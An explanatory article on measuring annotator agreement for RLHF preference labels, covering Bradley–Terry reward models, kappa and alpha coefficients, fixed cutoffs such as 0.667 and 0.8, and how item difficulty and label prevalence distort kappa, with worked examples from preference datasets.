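# Fixed agreement cutoffs and repeated-annotation baselines for judging human preference labels

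## Preference labels, reward models and measures of agreement

A preference label records which of two or more AI responses a person, called an annotator, judged best. Developers of chat assistants collect large numbers of these labels and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. They then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Mistakes in the labels can pass through the reward model into the assistant, so developers check the labels, usually by asking several annotators to judge the same comparison and counting how often their answers match.

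Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. One prompt in MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons, reads "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" The first response is 356 words long and lists factors to consider, including style. The second is 53 words long and treats the choice as a matter of personal preference. Annotators split over which was better, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the split to length, since some people want the detail and others do not. It is hard to say that either group has made a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about preference data in general. People make these judgements under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

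There are two approaches to judging whether annotators agree enough. A fixed cutoff requires an agreement coefficient to reach a set value, such as 0.667 or 0.8, whatever the task. With a repeated-annotation baseline, people label the same items a second time, and the agreement between the two rounds is the standard for judging the dataset. Both approaches depend on the same few formulas and on what the annotators were asked to do.

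### How annotators record a preference

In the simplest design, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and must pick one. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, points out that this forces annotators to name a winner even when they have no clear preference. Many projects therefore allow ties. Annotators for *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, chose between "Response A Win", "Response B Win" and "Tie".

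Other designs also ask how strong the preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, participants chose between "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". In MultiPref, four annotators judge each pair and either declare a tie or mark their favourite as significantly or slightly better. In HelpSteer2, the other dataset that Zhang and colleagues studied, three to five annotators per pair scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 rather than comparing the responses directly. Zhang and colleagues derived the preference by subtracting one score from the other, counting a gap of one point as slight and a gap of two or more as significant.

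These choices affect any later agreement figure. Two annotators who answer "A much better" and "A slightly better" agree if the analyst counts only which side they chose, but disagree if the analyst counts all five options separately. The labels collected may also differ from the labels used to train a model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept 821 judgements after quality checks, including 148 ties, but fitted and tested its reward model on only 291 clear preferences, because the "slightly better" choices had proved unstable when participants repeated them. An agreement coefficient for all 821 judgements would be weak evidence of agreement on those 291.

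### How a reward model learns from the labels

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a hidden strength p, a positive number, and sets the probability that a judge prefers the first item to the second at

P(first preferred) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the version that developers use by writing each strength as p = exp(r), where the score r can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁) then gives

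P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number, r. For each label, the training procedure computes the loss

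loss = −log P(chosen response preferred)

and adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller. If the chosen response leads by two points the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points the loss is 2.13, and the adjustment is correspondingly larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the formula does not claim that human values are literally a single number. It is a convenient approximation.

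Annotator disagreement affects the reward model through this loss. Suppose that three of four annotators prefer the first response and that all four labels go into training. For this pair alone, the loss is lowest when the formula gives the first response a probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 points, so the score gap reflects the split. If the developer instead trains only on the majority label, as is common, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and nothing in the data marks the pair as contested. Keeping all the labels may not preserve the split either, since a real model has to fit thousands of pairs at once. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one response about as decisively on divided pairs as on agreed ones, even after training on every annotator's label.

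Ties need separate treatment because the basic formula has only two outcomes. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which concerns video generation, reports that the standard model often leaves a sizeable gap between the scores of two videos that people judged equal. It used an extended formula with an explicit probability for a tie, which brings the scores of tied videos closer together. Many developers discard ties, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did.

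### Observed agreement and the correction for chance

Observed agreement, written A here, is the share of pairs of labels on the same item that match. With two annotators it is just the share of items on which they chose alike. With more annotators, each item has its own agreement figure. If c people label an item and nₖ of them choose category k, then

agreement on the item = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (c(c − 1))

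and A is the average over all items. Four annotators who split three to one agree at a rate of 0.5, since three of the six possible pairs match. A two-two split gives 0.33. The measure is harsh in this respect: one dissenter in four halves the score.

Some matches happen by luck. Two people who toss coins will match on half of all two-way choices and on a third of three-way choices (with a three-sided coin), so raw percentages from the two designs are not comparable. The standard remedy is to estimate the agreement that chance alone would produce, E, and to ask how much of the remaining room the annotators filled:

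kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative when annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

The table shows the arithmetic with numbers from an example in Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, where two people sort 100 utterances into two types. Here the types stand for "first response better" and "second response better".

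| | Annotator Y: first better | Annotator Y: second better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator X: first better | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Annotator X: second better | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 20 + 50 = 70 items, so A = 0.70. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, estimates chance agreement, E, from how often each annotator chose each response. X chose the first response 40% of the time and Y 30% of the time. If their choices were independent, both would choose the first on 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of items and both the second on 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. So E = 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54, and kappa = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.348.

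Cohen's formula covers two annotators. Fleiss's kappa covers any number, provided that every item has the same number of labels. It pools all the annotators' labels before estimating chance agreement. If pₖ is the share of all labels in category k, then E = Σ pₖ². In the table, 70 of the 200 labels favour the first response, so E = 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 and the coefficient is 0.341. Despite its name, Fleiss's kappa does not extend Cohen's. Artstein and Poesio trace it to an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and blame the name for much of the later confusion.

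Krippendorff's alpha, from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two labels on the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two labels in the dataset, whichever items they belong to. For a two-way choice with n₁ labels of one kind, n₂ of the other and n in all, Dₑ = 2n₁n₂ / (n(n − 1)). The table gives Dₒ = 0.30 and Dₑ = 2 × 70 × 130 / (200 × 199) = 0.457, so alpha = 0.344.

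| Coefficient | How it estimates chance | Expected agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | each annotator's own shares | 0.540 | 0.348 |
| Fleiss's kappa | pooled shares | 0.545 | 0.341 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | pooled shares, corrected for sample size | 0.543 | 0.344 |

Alpha therefore differs from Fleiss's kappa only by a small-sample correction, as long as the labels are plain categories and none is missing. The formulas show that two-annotator alpha is a near relative of Scott's pi, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) equates it with Cohen's kappa. The correction is trivial with 100 items but large with ten. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers match on six of ten items, and alpha is 0.095. It would be 0.048 without the correction.

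Researchers have long disagreed about which coefficient to prefer. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that Cohen's kappa goes up when two annotators use the categories in different proportions, which is itself a form of disagreement. Artstein and Poesio find this less paradoxical than it sounds. In their view, the choice depends on whether chance agreement should mean agreement between these two particular people or between any two people who might have done the job. Preference datasets usually draw on a pool of annotators, such as the crowdworkers on one platform, and it doesn't matter which member labelled which pair, so the pooled coefficients suit them better. In the table, the choice of coefficient makes a difference of 0.007.

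Alpha has the practical advantages of tolerating missing labels and allowing for degrees of disagreement. An item with only one label drops out of the calculation. On a five-point preference scale, an analyst can set the distance between two labels to the square of the steps between them, so that "A much better" against "A slightly better" counts 1 and "A much better" against "B much better" counts 16. The choice of distance can change alpha substantially. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. The ratings have an alpha of 0.48 when treated as unordered categories and 0.76 when treated as ranks, because most of the disagreements were one step apart. The first figure falls below a cutoff of 0.667 and the second above it. Resampling the data gave a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81 for the second figure.

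### The shortcut for two-way choices

Many preference datasets publish only a percentage of agreement. For a two-way choice it converts easily. Suppose both answers are equally common, so that each annotator picks the first response half the time. Chance agreement is then

E = ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

and the general formula becomes

kappa = (A − ½) / (1 − ½) = 2A − 1

Agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46. Agreement of 80% gives 0.60, and a kappa of 0.8 takes 90% agreement.

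The condition is not very restrictive. If the interface shuffles which response appears first, annotators will choose "first" and "second" about equally often, however good or bad the responses are, unless they tend to favour one position. Moderate imbalance makes little difference. With labels split 60 to 40, agreement of 73% gives a chance-corrected value of 0.44, compared with 0.46 from 2A − 1. At 70 to 30 the corrected value falls to 0.36, and 2A − 1 is noticeably too high. Krippendorff's ten-item example had the same 70 to 30 split, and 2A − 1 would give 0.20 there, while alpha is 0.095.

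The shortcut also fails when annotators can choose a tie, because there are then three possible answers. Human annotators for *TaP* agreed nearly 80% of the time, but kappa also depends on how often they chose each option. If they had used the three options equally often, chance agreement would be one third and kappa about 0.70. If they had hardly ever used the tie, kappa would be close to 0.60.

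The same algebra shows how large a majority these numbers require. Suppose that on every pair a share p of the annotator pool would choose the more popular response. Two randomly drawn annotators then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and kappa is (2p − 1)². A kappa of 0.46 corresponds to a majority of 84 to 16 on every pair, which most people would call a clear verdict. A kappa of 0.8 requires a majority of about 95 to 5. Real datasets mix easy pairs with contested ones, and a dataset where annotators agree unanimously on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest would also have a kappa of 0.46.

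### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Researchers use agreement as evidence of reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability according to what is repeated.

Stability is one person's consistency over time. A retest measures it by having the same annotator label the same item again after a delay. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They favoured the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

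Reproducibility, which Krippendorff also calls replicability, is how consistently different people label the same items when they work independently from the same instructions. Agreement between a dataset's annotators measures it within one pool. A replication, in which other annotators label the same items, measures it more directly and can show whether the result holds for a different pool (a later section explains cross-kappa, the coefficient for that comparison). Some replications also change the guidelines to test how far the labels depend on the wording, which goes beyond Krippendorff's definition because the instructions are no longer fixed.

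He attaches conditions that are easy to break. Annotators must not confer, must work from the written instructions alone, and must be ordinary enough that other people could replace them. Recruiting acquaintances, giving undocumented training and settling doubtful cases by discussion all raise agreement without making the labels more reproducible.

Accuracy is agreement with a trusted standard. Krippendorff ranks it as the strongest evidence, followed by reproducibility and then stability, but he recommends reproducibility in practice because trusted standards are rarely available. A preference question like the necklace one has no answer key at all, so researchers can only plant items whose answer is beyond dispute. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which collected ratings of how similar two responses are, used all three checks. It compared annotators with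 one another. It also showed them some pairs again after a delay, with the order reversed, and they repeated their exact overall rating on the five-point scale in 16 of 24 cases. Finally, it planted pairs of identical responses, which received the top score in 46 of 48 ratings. This last result is good evidence that the annotators were paying attention, but much weaker evidence that they were accurate on pairs that are hard to judge.

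Reproducibility ranks above stability because it covers more sources of error. Two annotators may disagree because they hold different views or because one of them would have answered differently on another day. Retesting the same annotators can separate these explanations, which low agreement between people cannot do alone, so a retest is useful even though it is the weaker test.

### Reliability and validity

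Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its users want it to capture, and even a highly reliable measurement can lack it. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. In preference labelling, a single word in the instructions can cause this problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. An annotator who always reads it as informative could pass every retest and still not measure what the developer intended. If a whole annotator pool shares that reading, its members will also agree with each other at a high rate, and neither a cutoff nor a replication within the pool will reveal the problem.

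Whether validity requires reliability depends on what the label records. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite because, if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not fit the data. This reasoning holds when a label records which response follows a written rule, since two annotators who disagree cannot both be right, but it does not hold for personal preferences. People's tastes can differ, so the annotator who wanted 356 words about necklaces and the one who wanted 53 may both have reported theirs correctly. Each annotator's choices should still be stable, because a choice that flips within three days is weak evidence of any taste.

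A third case is a developer who trains one reward model for all users. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry training as fitting a single score whose probabilities approximate the choices of the annotator population. For that purpose, individual labels may differ, but the proportions must be reproducible. If 84% of one sample from the pool prefer the short answer, about 84% of a second sample should too.

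## Where the fixed cutoffs come from and how preference datasets score on them

The two best-known sets of cutoffs predate reward models. One comes from a 1977 statistics paper on medical diagnosis, and the other from content analysis, the branch of communication research in which people sort newspaper articles, speeches or broadcasts into categories.

### The Landis and Koch bands

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, set out a general method for testing how far observers agree. They illustrated it with diagnoses by two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who had each examined patients for multiple sclerosis. Each neurologist later reviewed the records from both cities, without seeing their own earlier diagnoses, and put every patient into one of four classes: certain, probable, possible (odds of 50:50), and doubtful or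 definitely not.

The two neurologists chose the same class for 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients (43%) and 33 of the 69 New Orleans patients (48%). They disagreed partly because the Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed the disease more readily. He or she called 84 of the Winnipeg patients certain cases, and the New Orleans neurologist called 44 of them certain. Kappa was 0.208 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.297 for the New Orleans patients.

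Landis and Koch named six ranges of kappa to describe such numbers consistently. The last column below, which is not theirs, converts each range into the percentage of matching labels on a two-way choice where both answers are equally common.

| Kappa | Label | Agreement on an even two-way choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.00 | Poor | below 50% |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | 50–60% |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 60–70% |
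| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 70–80% |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 80–90% |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | 90–100% |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the multiple sclerosis example, not as a minimum that other data should reach. Their Winnipeg figure of 0.208 falls in the gap between "slight" and "fair".

The rest of their analysis shows how easily a result can change bands. They recalculated kappa under looser definitions of agreement. Counting "certain" and "probable" as a match raised the two coefficients to 0.328 and 0.332. Also counting "possible" and "doubtful" as a match gave 0.408 and 0.386. Counting any two neighbouring classes as a match gave 0.596 for Winnipeg and 0.789 for New Orleans. The same diagnoses of the same New Orleans patients were therefore "fair" or "substantial", depending on how the analyst defined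 agreement. A team with a five-point preference scale can similarly compare the exact answers, compare only which response won, or give partial credit for near misses.

Medical researchers adopted the bands anyway. Artstein and Poesio report that many of them find the bands appropriate, and that they generally consider values above 0.4 adequate. When two labels are equally common, a value of 0.4 means that annotators agree 70% of the time.

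### Krippendorff's 0.667 and 0.8

Krippendorff's cutoffs are stricter. His 1980 textbook on content analysis treated an alpha above 0.8 as good and said that values between 0.667 and 0.8 supported only "highly tentative and cautious" conclusions. Artstein and Poesio read the 2004 edition as requiring at least 0.8 for any serious purpose, and quote his remark that even this "is a pretty low standard". Kimberly Neuendorf's 2002 textbook compared several proposals and concluded that everyone would accept 0.9 or more, that 0.8 or more would be acceptable in most situations, and that there was great disagreement about anything lower.

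The lower number is still in use, however. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a program that researchers use to code texts, lists the recommendations in Krippendorff's 2019 edition. These are to aim for an alpha of 1, reject data below 0.667, and in most cases treat 0.8 as reliable.

An alpha of 0.667 means that annotators disagreed a third as often as chance would produce, and 0.8 means a fifth as often. The formula gives no reason to treat a third as the most disagreement anyone can tolerate. Artstein and Poesio trace the convention back to the 1980 book but report no calculation behind it. They describe deciding on an adequate level of agreement as "little more than a black art".

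Krippendorff thought the cutoff should depend on how much validity the results need, as ATLAS.ti notes, so a study whose mistakes would have serious consequences needs a higher cutoff than an exploratory study. The software that Hayes and Krippendorff released in 2007 tests data against several possible cutoffs, from 0.5 to 0.9, and the researcher chooses which to apply.

The test also accounts for sampling error. The program draws pairs of judgements at random from the data, recalculates alpha, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of results below the minimum estimates the risk that the true alpha is too low. Krippendorff recommends accepting data only if this risk is 5% or less, so a coefficient just above the minimum isn't enough. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, where alpha was 0.76, the risk was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

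### How the cutoffs reached language research

In the early 1990s, language researchers began to annotate things less clear-cut than grammar, such as where one topic in a conversation ends and the next begins. They measured agreement in several ways, including how often each annotator matched the majority. In 1996 the computational linguist Jean Carletta proposed that they adopt a chance-corrected coefficient, as content analysts had done long before. She also passed on the content analysts' convention that a value above 0.8 was good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio call her proposals enormously influential. From then on, researchers in the field aimed for 0.8, or for 0.67 if they missed it.

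The convention changed a little when Carletta adopted it. Krippendorff had been writing about alpha, and she applied his numbers to a version of Fleiss's kappa, which makes almost no difference for plain categories. Krippendorff's "highly tentative and cautious" also became "tentative". The change of purpose mattered more. Content analysts use labels as evidence for a conclusion, for example about how newspapers cover an election, while language researchers often use them to train a model. Simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Carletta later showed that agreement is a poor guide to how well a model will learn from the labels (a later section covers these simulations).

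The cutoffs also affected what researchers chose to annotate. Artstein and Poesio describe a scheme from the late 1990s, called DAMSL, that let annotators assign several functions to one utterance. A reply to a question, for instance, can state a fact and also confirm that the speaker understood the question. One test of the scheme found a kappa of 0.76 for marking answers, 0.42 for marking agreement and 0.15 for marking commitments to future action. Because of low figures like these, many researchers returned to schemes with a single label per utterance. One such scheme raised kappa to 0.80 by giving annotators a simpler question, whether an utterance was a "statement" or an "acknowledgement". Artstein and Poesio consider the assumption behind single labels, that an utterance does only one of these things, "somewhat dubious".

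A preference project under pressure to reach a cutoff could do the same by dropping the prompts that divide people, or by writing guidelines that settle matters of taste with a fixed rule, such as "always prefer the shorter answer". Agreement would rise, but the labels would contain less information about what people like.

### The case for a fixed cutoff

Some minimum is necessary because a test of whether agreement beats chance is far too easy to pass. Landis and Koch found that two neurologists agreed significantly more often than chance, at the 1% level, even though they gave the same diagnosis to fewer than half the patients. With enough labels, even a kappa of 0.05 would pass. Hayes and Krippendorff therefore call the comparison with chance irrelevant to reliability. Researchers need a numerical cutoff to decide whether the remaining disagreement is tolerable.

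Choosing the cutoff in advance also restrains a team that would rather accept a large batch of comparisons than pay for it again. *Krippendorff's alpha*, a guide from Appen, which sells data labelling, recommends writing the minimum into the project plan so that nobody can rationalise the results later. Its rules follow Krippendorff's bands. Data with an alpha of 0.8 or above may go into training, and data between 0.667 and 0.8 are for exploratory work only. Below 0.667, the team should discard the labels, revise the guidelines and start again.

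Another argument is that a common standard makes studies comparable. Hayes and Krippendorff were writing for a field with too many measures. One survey had counted 43 for unordered categories alone, so researchers could choose a flattering one. The coefficient S, for example, rises when a form includes options that nobody uses, because it sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options on the form. If two annotators match on 70% of two-way choices, S is 0.4. If the form has two further options that nobody picks, the same answers give (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. Alpha depends only on the options that people use, and Krippendorff argues that it lets researchers judge many kinds of data by the same standard.

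The argument that matters most for preference labels is that a team can always attribute disagreement about which response is better to differences in taste, when sometimes the cause is bad instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test for reward models that judge answers about images, had this problem with its instructions during development. In the pilot rounds, experts hired at $250 an hour still disagreed a good deal. Some objected to details that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil in an unclear photograph. The researchers rewrote the instructions to concentrate on major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as one. The share of responses on which all three annotators gave the same verdict about correctness then rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and the measure of agreement about which response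 was better rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

This is good evidence that a team should check its instructions when agreement is low. It is weaker evidence for any particular cutoff, since Yasunaga and colleagues improved their labels without relying on one. The new instructions also changed what annotators were asked, so someone who prefers one response because of a small flaw in the other now has less room to record that preference.

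The arguments about rationalising and excuses support committing to a cutoff in advance, but a team can commit to any number, including one taken from a small replication, so neither argument favours 0.667 in particular. Only the comparability argument requires the same number everywhere, and it works only if a given kappa means much the same thing in different datasets. That is doubtful, because kappa also depends on how common each answer is and how many difficult items the dataset contains, as the next section explains.

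### What preference datasets report

In 2022, when RLHF was new, Anthropic's paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant reported that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. OpenAI's paper that year on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that its training-data labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Treated as two-way choices, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.26 and 0.46. The Anthropic figure compares two different groups, so it is weak evidence of how consistent the crowdworkers were with one another. The InstructGPT kappa would be higher if labellers often declared ties, but it would still be only about 0.60 if all three answers were equally common.

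Later datasets report higher agreement, but in forms that are hard to compare. The *TaP* annotators, who could choose a tie, agreed nearly 80% of the time, which gives a kappa between about 0.60 and 0.70. At exactly 80% agreement, kappa would reach the 0.667 cutoff only if ties made up at least an eighth of the labels.

Yasunaga and colleagues report unanimity among three annotators rather than agreement between pairs. For a yes-or-no question this converts easily. When all three give the same answer, every pair matches, and when they split two to one, one pair in three matches. Unanimity on 75% of responses therefore means pairwise agreement of

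0.75 + 0.25 × ⅓ = 0.83

and a kappa of 0.67 if annotators judged half the responses correct. Any other proportion raises chance agreement and lowers the result. If they judged 70% of responses correct, kappa would be 0.60. So 0.67 is the most that these labels could score, and before the revision of the instructions the maximum was 0.48. These are also judgements of whether a response is correct, which ought to be easier to agree on than judgements of which response is better.

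No such conversion works for the comparisons themselves. Annotators chose the first response, the second, or "about equal", and Yasunaga and colleagues report a "rate of non-disagreement" of 0.75. If this means the three annotators did not give three different answers, random choices would score 0.78. If it means no two annotators picked opposite winners, random choices would score 0.56. The second reading is more plausible, since experts presumably did better than chance, but neither reading determines a value of kappa. Yasunaga and colleagues then removed the comparisons on which all three annotators differed or the majority saw no difference, so the published benchmark is less contested than the 0.75 suggests.

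Of these projects, only *Reward Lightning*, the video study, directly reports a chance-corrected coefficient. Its Fleiss's kappa was 0.68 (95% interval ±0.03) on a random sample of 1,000 pairs of videos.

| Dataset | Reported agreement | Kappa | 0.61 ("substantial") | 0.667 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness data (2022) | about 63%, researchers with crowdworkers | 0.26 | fails | fails | fails |
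| InstructGPT (2022) | about 73% | 0.46, or up to 0.60 with ties | fails | fails | fails |
| *TaP* (2025) | nearly 80%, with ties | 0.60–0.70 | probably passes | depends on ties | fails |
| Yasunaga and colleagues, correctness (2025) | 75% unanimous among three | at most 0.67 | depends on balance | borderline at best | fails |
| Yasunaga and colleagues, comparisons (2025) | 75% "non-disagreement" | no valid conversion | unknown | unknown | unknown |
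| *Reward Lightning* (2026) | kappa of 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.68 | passes | too close to call | fails |

None of the datasets with a usable agreement figure reaches 0.8, a level Krippendorff thought rather low. The newer datasets cluster around 0.667, so small decisions about ties and rounding determine whether they meet that cutoff.

*Reward Lightning* describes its 0.68 as "substantial agreement", which is the Landis and Koch label, but under Krippendorff's convention the same number supports only tentative conclusions. It may not support even those, because its interval, 0.65 to 0.71, includes values below the 0.667 cutoff. If the sampling error is roughly normal, the chance that the true value is below the cutoff is about one in five, well above the 5% that Krippendorff recommends.

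The annotators' preparation is another reason for caution. Before the main work, the five of them rated trial batches of 200 pairs, discussed their conflicts to unify their standards, and repeated this until agreement stopped changing. These discussions violate Krippendorff's condition that annotators work from the written instructions alone. The 0.68 therefore measures how well these five people agreed after they had worked out a shared view. Five new annotators with the same document might well score lower, and measuring the difference would require a replication.

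Annotators scored each video from 1 to 3 for motion, visual quality and how well it matched the prompt, and a formula turned the weighted totals into a win, a loss or a tie. The agreement coefficient does not cover 17,000 of the 64,390 training pairs, because the project assigned their winners by rule. Real footage beat generated footage, and videos made in many computing steps beat those made in a few. Annotators did not choose these labels, so their agreement can't show whether the labels are right.

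Appen's rules, applied literally, would have ruled out training on the labels from either *Reward Lightning* or InstructGPT. The *Reward Lightning* labels would have been fit only for exploratory work, and OpenAI would have had to revise its guidelines for InstructGPT and relabel everything. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the labels anyway, and people preferred its answers to those of the much larger GPT-3.

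## Why the same kappa can mean different things in two datasets

Kappa depends on the quality of the labels, but also on which items the annotators saw, how common each answer was and what the analyst counted as a match.

### Easy and hard items

Suppose a dataset mixes clear pairs, where one response is plainly better, with close pairs, where the difference is small. Each annotator chooses the better response with probability 0.95 on a clear pair and 0.6 on a close one. Two annotators match when both choose the better response or both choose the worse:

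clear pairs: 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

close pairs: 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

If the interface shuffles the order of the responses, kappa is 2A − 1, where A is the observed agreement rate. This gives 0.81 for the clear pairs and 0.04 for the close ones. The whole dataset's kappa is the average of these two values, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind.

| Share of clear pairs | Observed agreement | Kappa | Landis and Koch label |
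|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.8% | 0.66 | Substantial |
| 50% | 71.3% | 0.43 | Moderate |
| 20% | 59.7% | 0.19 | Slight |

Every row has the same annotators behaving the same way. To reach a kappa of 0.667, they would need at least 81% of the pairs to be clear, and to reach 0.8 they would need almost 99%.

A cutoff can even favour the worse team. Careless annotators who choose the better response on 90% of clear pairs and choose at random on close ones would have a kappa of 0.51 on the dataset with 80% clear pairs. The careful team scores 0.19 on the dataset with 20% clear pairs, so a minimum of 0.4 would reject its labels and accept the careless ones.

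Developers decide the mix of clear and close pairs when they choose which responses to compare. Two models of very different ability produce mostly clear pairs, while two attempts by one model produce closer ones. For *Reward Lightning*, 30,000 of the training pairs are videos that one model made from different random seeds. The researchers also removed every pair with a severe fault, such as a black screen or heavy distortion. Annotators would have agreed easily when only one video was broken, so this filter probably lowered kappa. Dropping pairs that annotators found too close to call raises kappa. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that nonrandom sampling of items can substantially bias estimated agreement.

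Defenders of cutoffs can rightly say that the dataset of close pairs is noisier. A single label on a close pair is barely better than a coin toss, and a kappa of 0.19 reflects that. The problem is how the team is supposed to respond to a low kappa. Appen's rule is to discard the labels, revise the guidelines and start again, but these annotators may already be doing as well as anyone could. Replacing the close pairs with clear ones would raise kappa at once, but a developer whose models already give good answers would lose the comparisons it needs most.

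### Rare labels and the kappa paradox

Kappa also falls when nearly all the labels are the same. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, a test of whether assistants know when to apply a user's remembered preferences, asked two annotators whether the request in each of 400 situations was natural and answerable. Their totals imply this table:

| | Second annotator: acceptable | Second annotator: not acceptable | Total |
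|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: acceptable | 391 | 6 | 397 |
| First annotator: not acceptable | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 394 | 6 | 400 |

The two annotators agreed on 391 of 400 situations, or 97.75%. Chance agreement is 0.9925 × 0.985 + 0.0075 × 0.015 = 0.9777, very slightly higher than the observed agreement, so kappa is −0.010. If the second annotator's six rejections had included the first annotator's three, agreement would have risen to only 99.25%, but kappa would have risen to 0.66. The same two people also agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the remembered preference applied, but kappa for that question was 0.985 because the researchers had designed half the situations for each answer.

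Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, described this as a paradox, along with a second one. Two annotators who agree on 60 of 100 items have a kappa of 0.13 if they say yes to 70 and 60 items, but 0.26 if they say yes to 60 and 30. The second pair differ more in how readily they say yes, and score higher. Three years later Ted Byrt and colleagues gave a formula for Cohen's kappa that accounts for both effects:

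kappa = (2A − 1 − P² + B²) / (1 − P² + B²)

P is the share of items on which both annotators said yes minus the share on which both said no. B is the difference between the two annotators' shares of yes answers. When nearly all answers are the same, P² is close to 1 and the denominator is tiny, so a few items can change kappa a lot. A larger B raises kappa if agreement stays the same. When P and B are both zero, the formula reduces to 2A − 1, which Byrt and colleagues recommended reporting beside kappa.

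The low value partly reflects real disagreement about the exceptions. Lu and colleagues point out that annotators can agree on the dominant category without agreeing on the exceptions to it. Their annotators rejected nine situations in total, and no two annotators rejected the same one. The labels are therefore good evidence that most of the requests were fine, but they don't help identify the bad ones.

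Safety labels raise the same problem, since most responses are usually safe. The statistician Martin Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, gives a formula for two equally accurate annotators who make their errors independently. If q is the probability that a label is right and u is the true share of unsafe responses, then

kappa = u(1 − u) / [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + u(1 − u)]

With q = 0.95, the annotators agree on 90.5% of responses whatever the value of u. Kappa does not stay constant:

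| Truly unsafe | Observed agreement | Kappa | "Unsafe" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 68% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 16% |

The last column, which follows from the same assumptions, shows why the fall in kappa matters. When only 1% of responses are unsafe, most of the "unsafe" labels are false alarms, even if the annotators are accurate. A developer who wants to train on those labels should worry about a kappa of 0.14. But it is a poor measure of the annotators' skill, and Bland concludes that kappa is specific to a population. A team that tested the same annotators on a sample chosen so that half the responses are unsafe would report a kappa of 0.81.

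Forced two-way preferences largely avoid this problem if the interface shuffles the responses, because P is then near zero. This also depends on how the analyst codes the answers. Suppose every pair compares a strong model with a weak one, and each annotator independently picks the strong model's response 95% of the time. Coding the labels as "first" or "second" gives a kappa of 0.81. Coding the same labels as "strong model" or "weak model" gives a kappa of 0, because the annotators agree on which model is usually better but agree only by chance on which pairs are exceptions.

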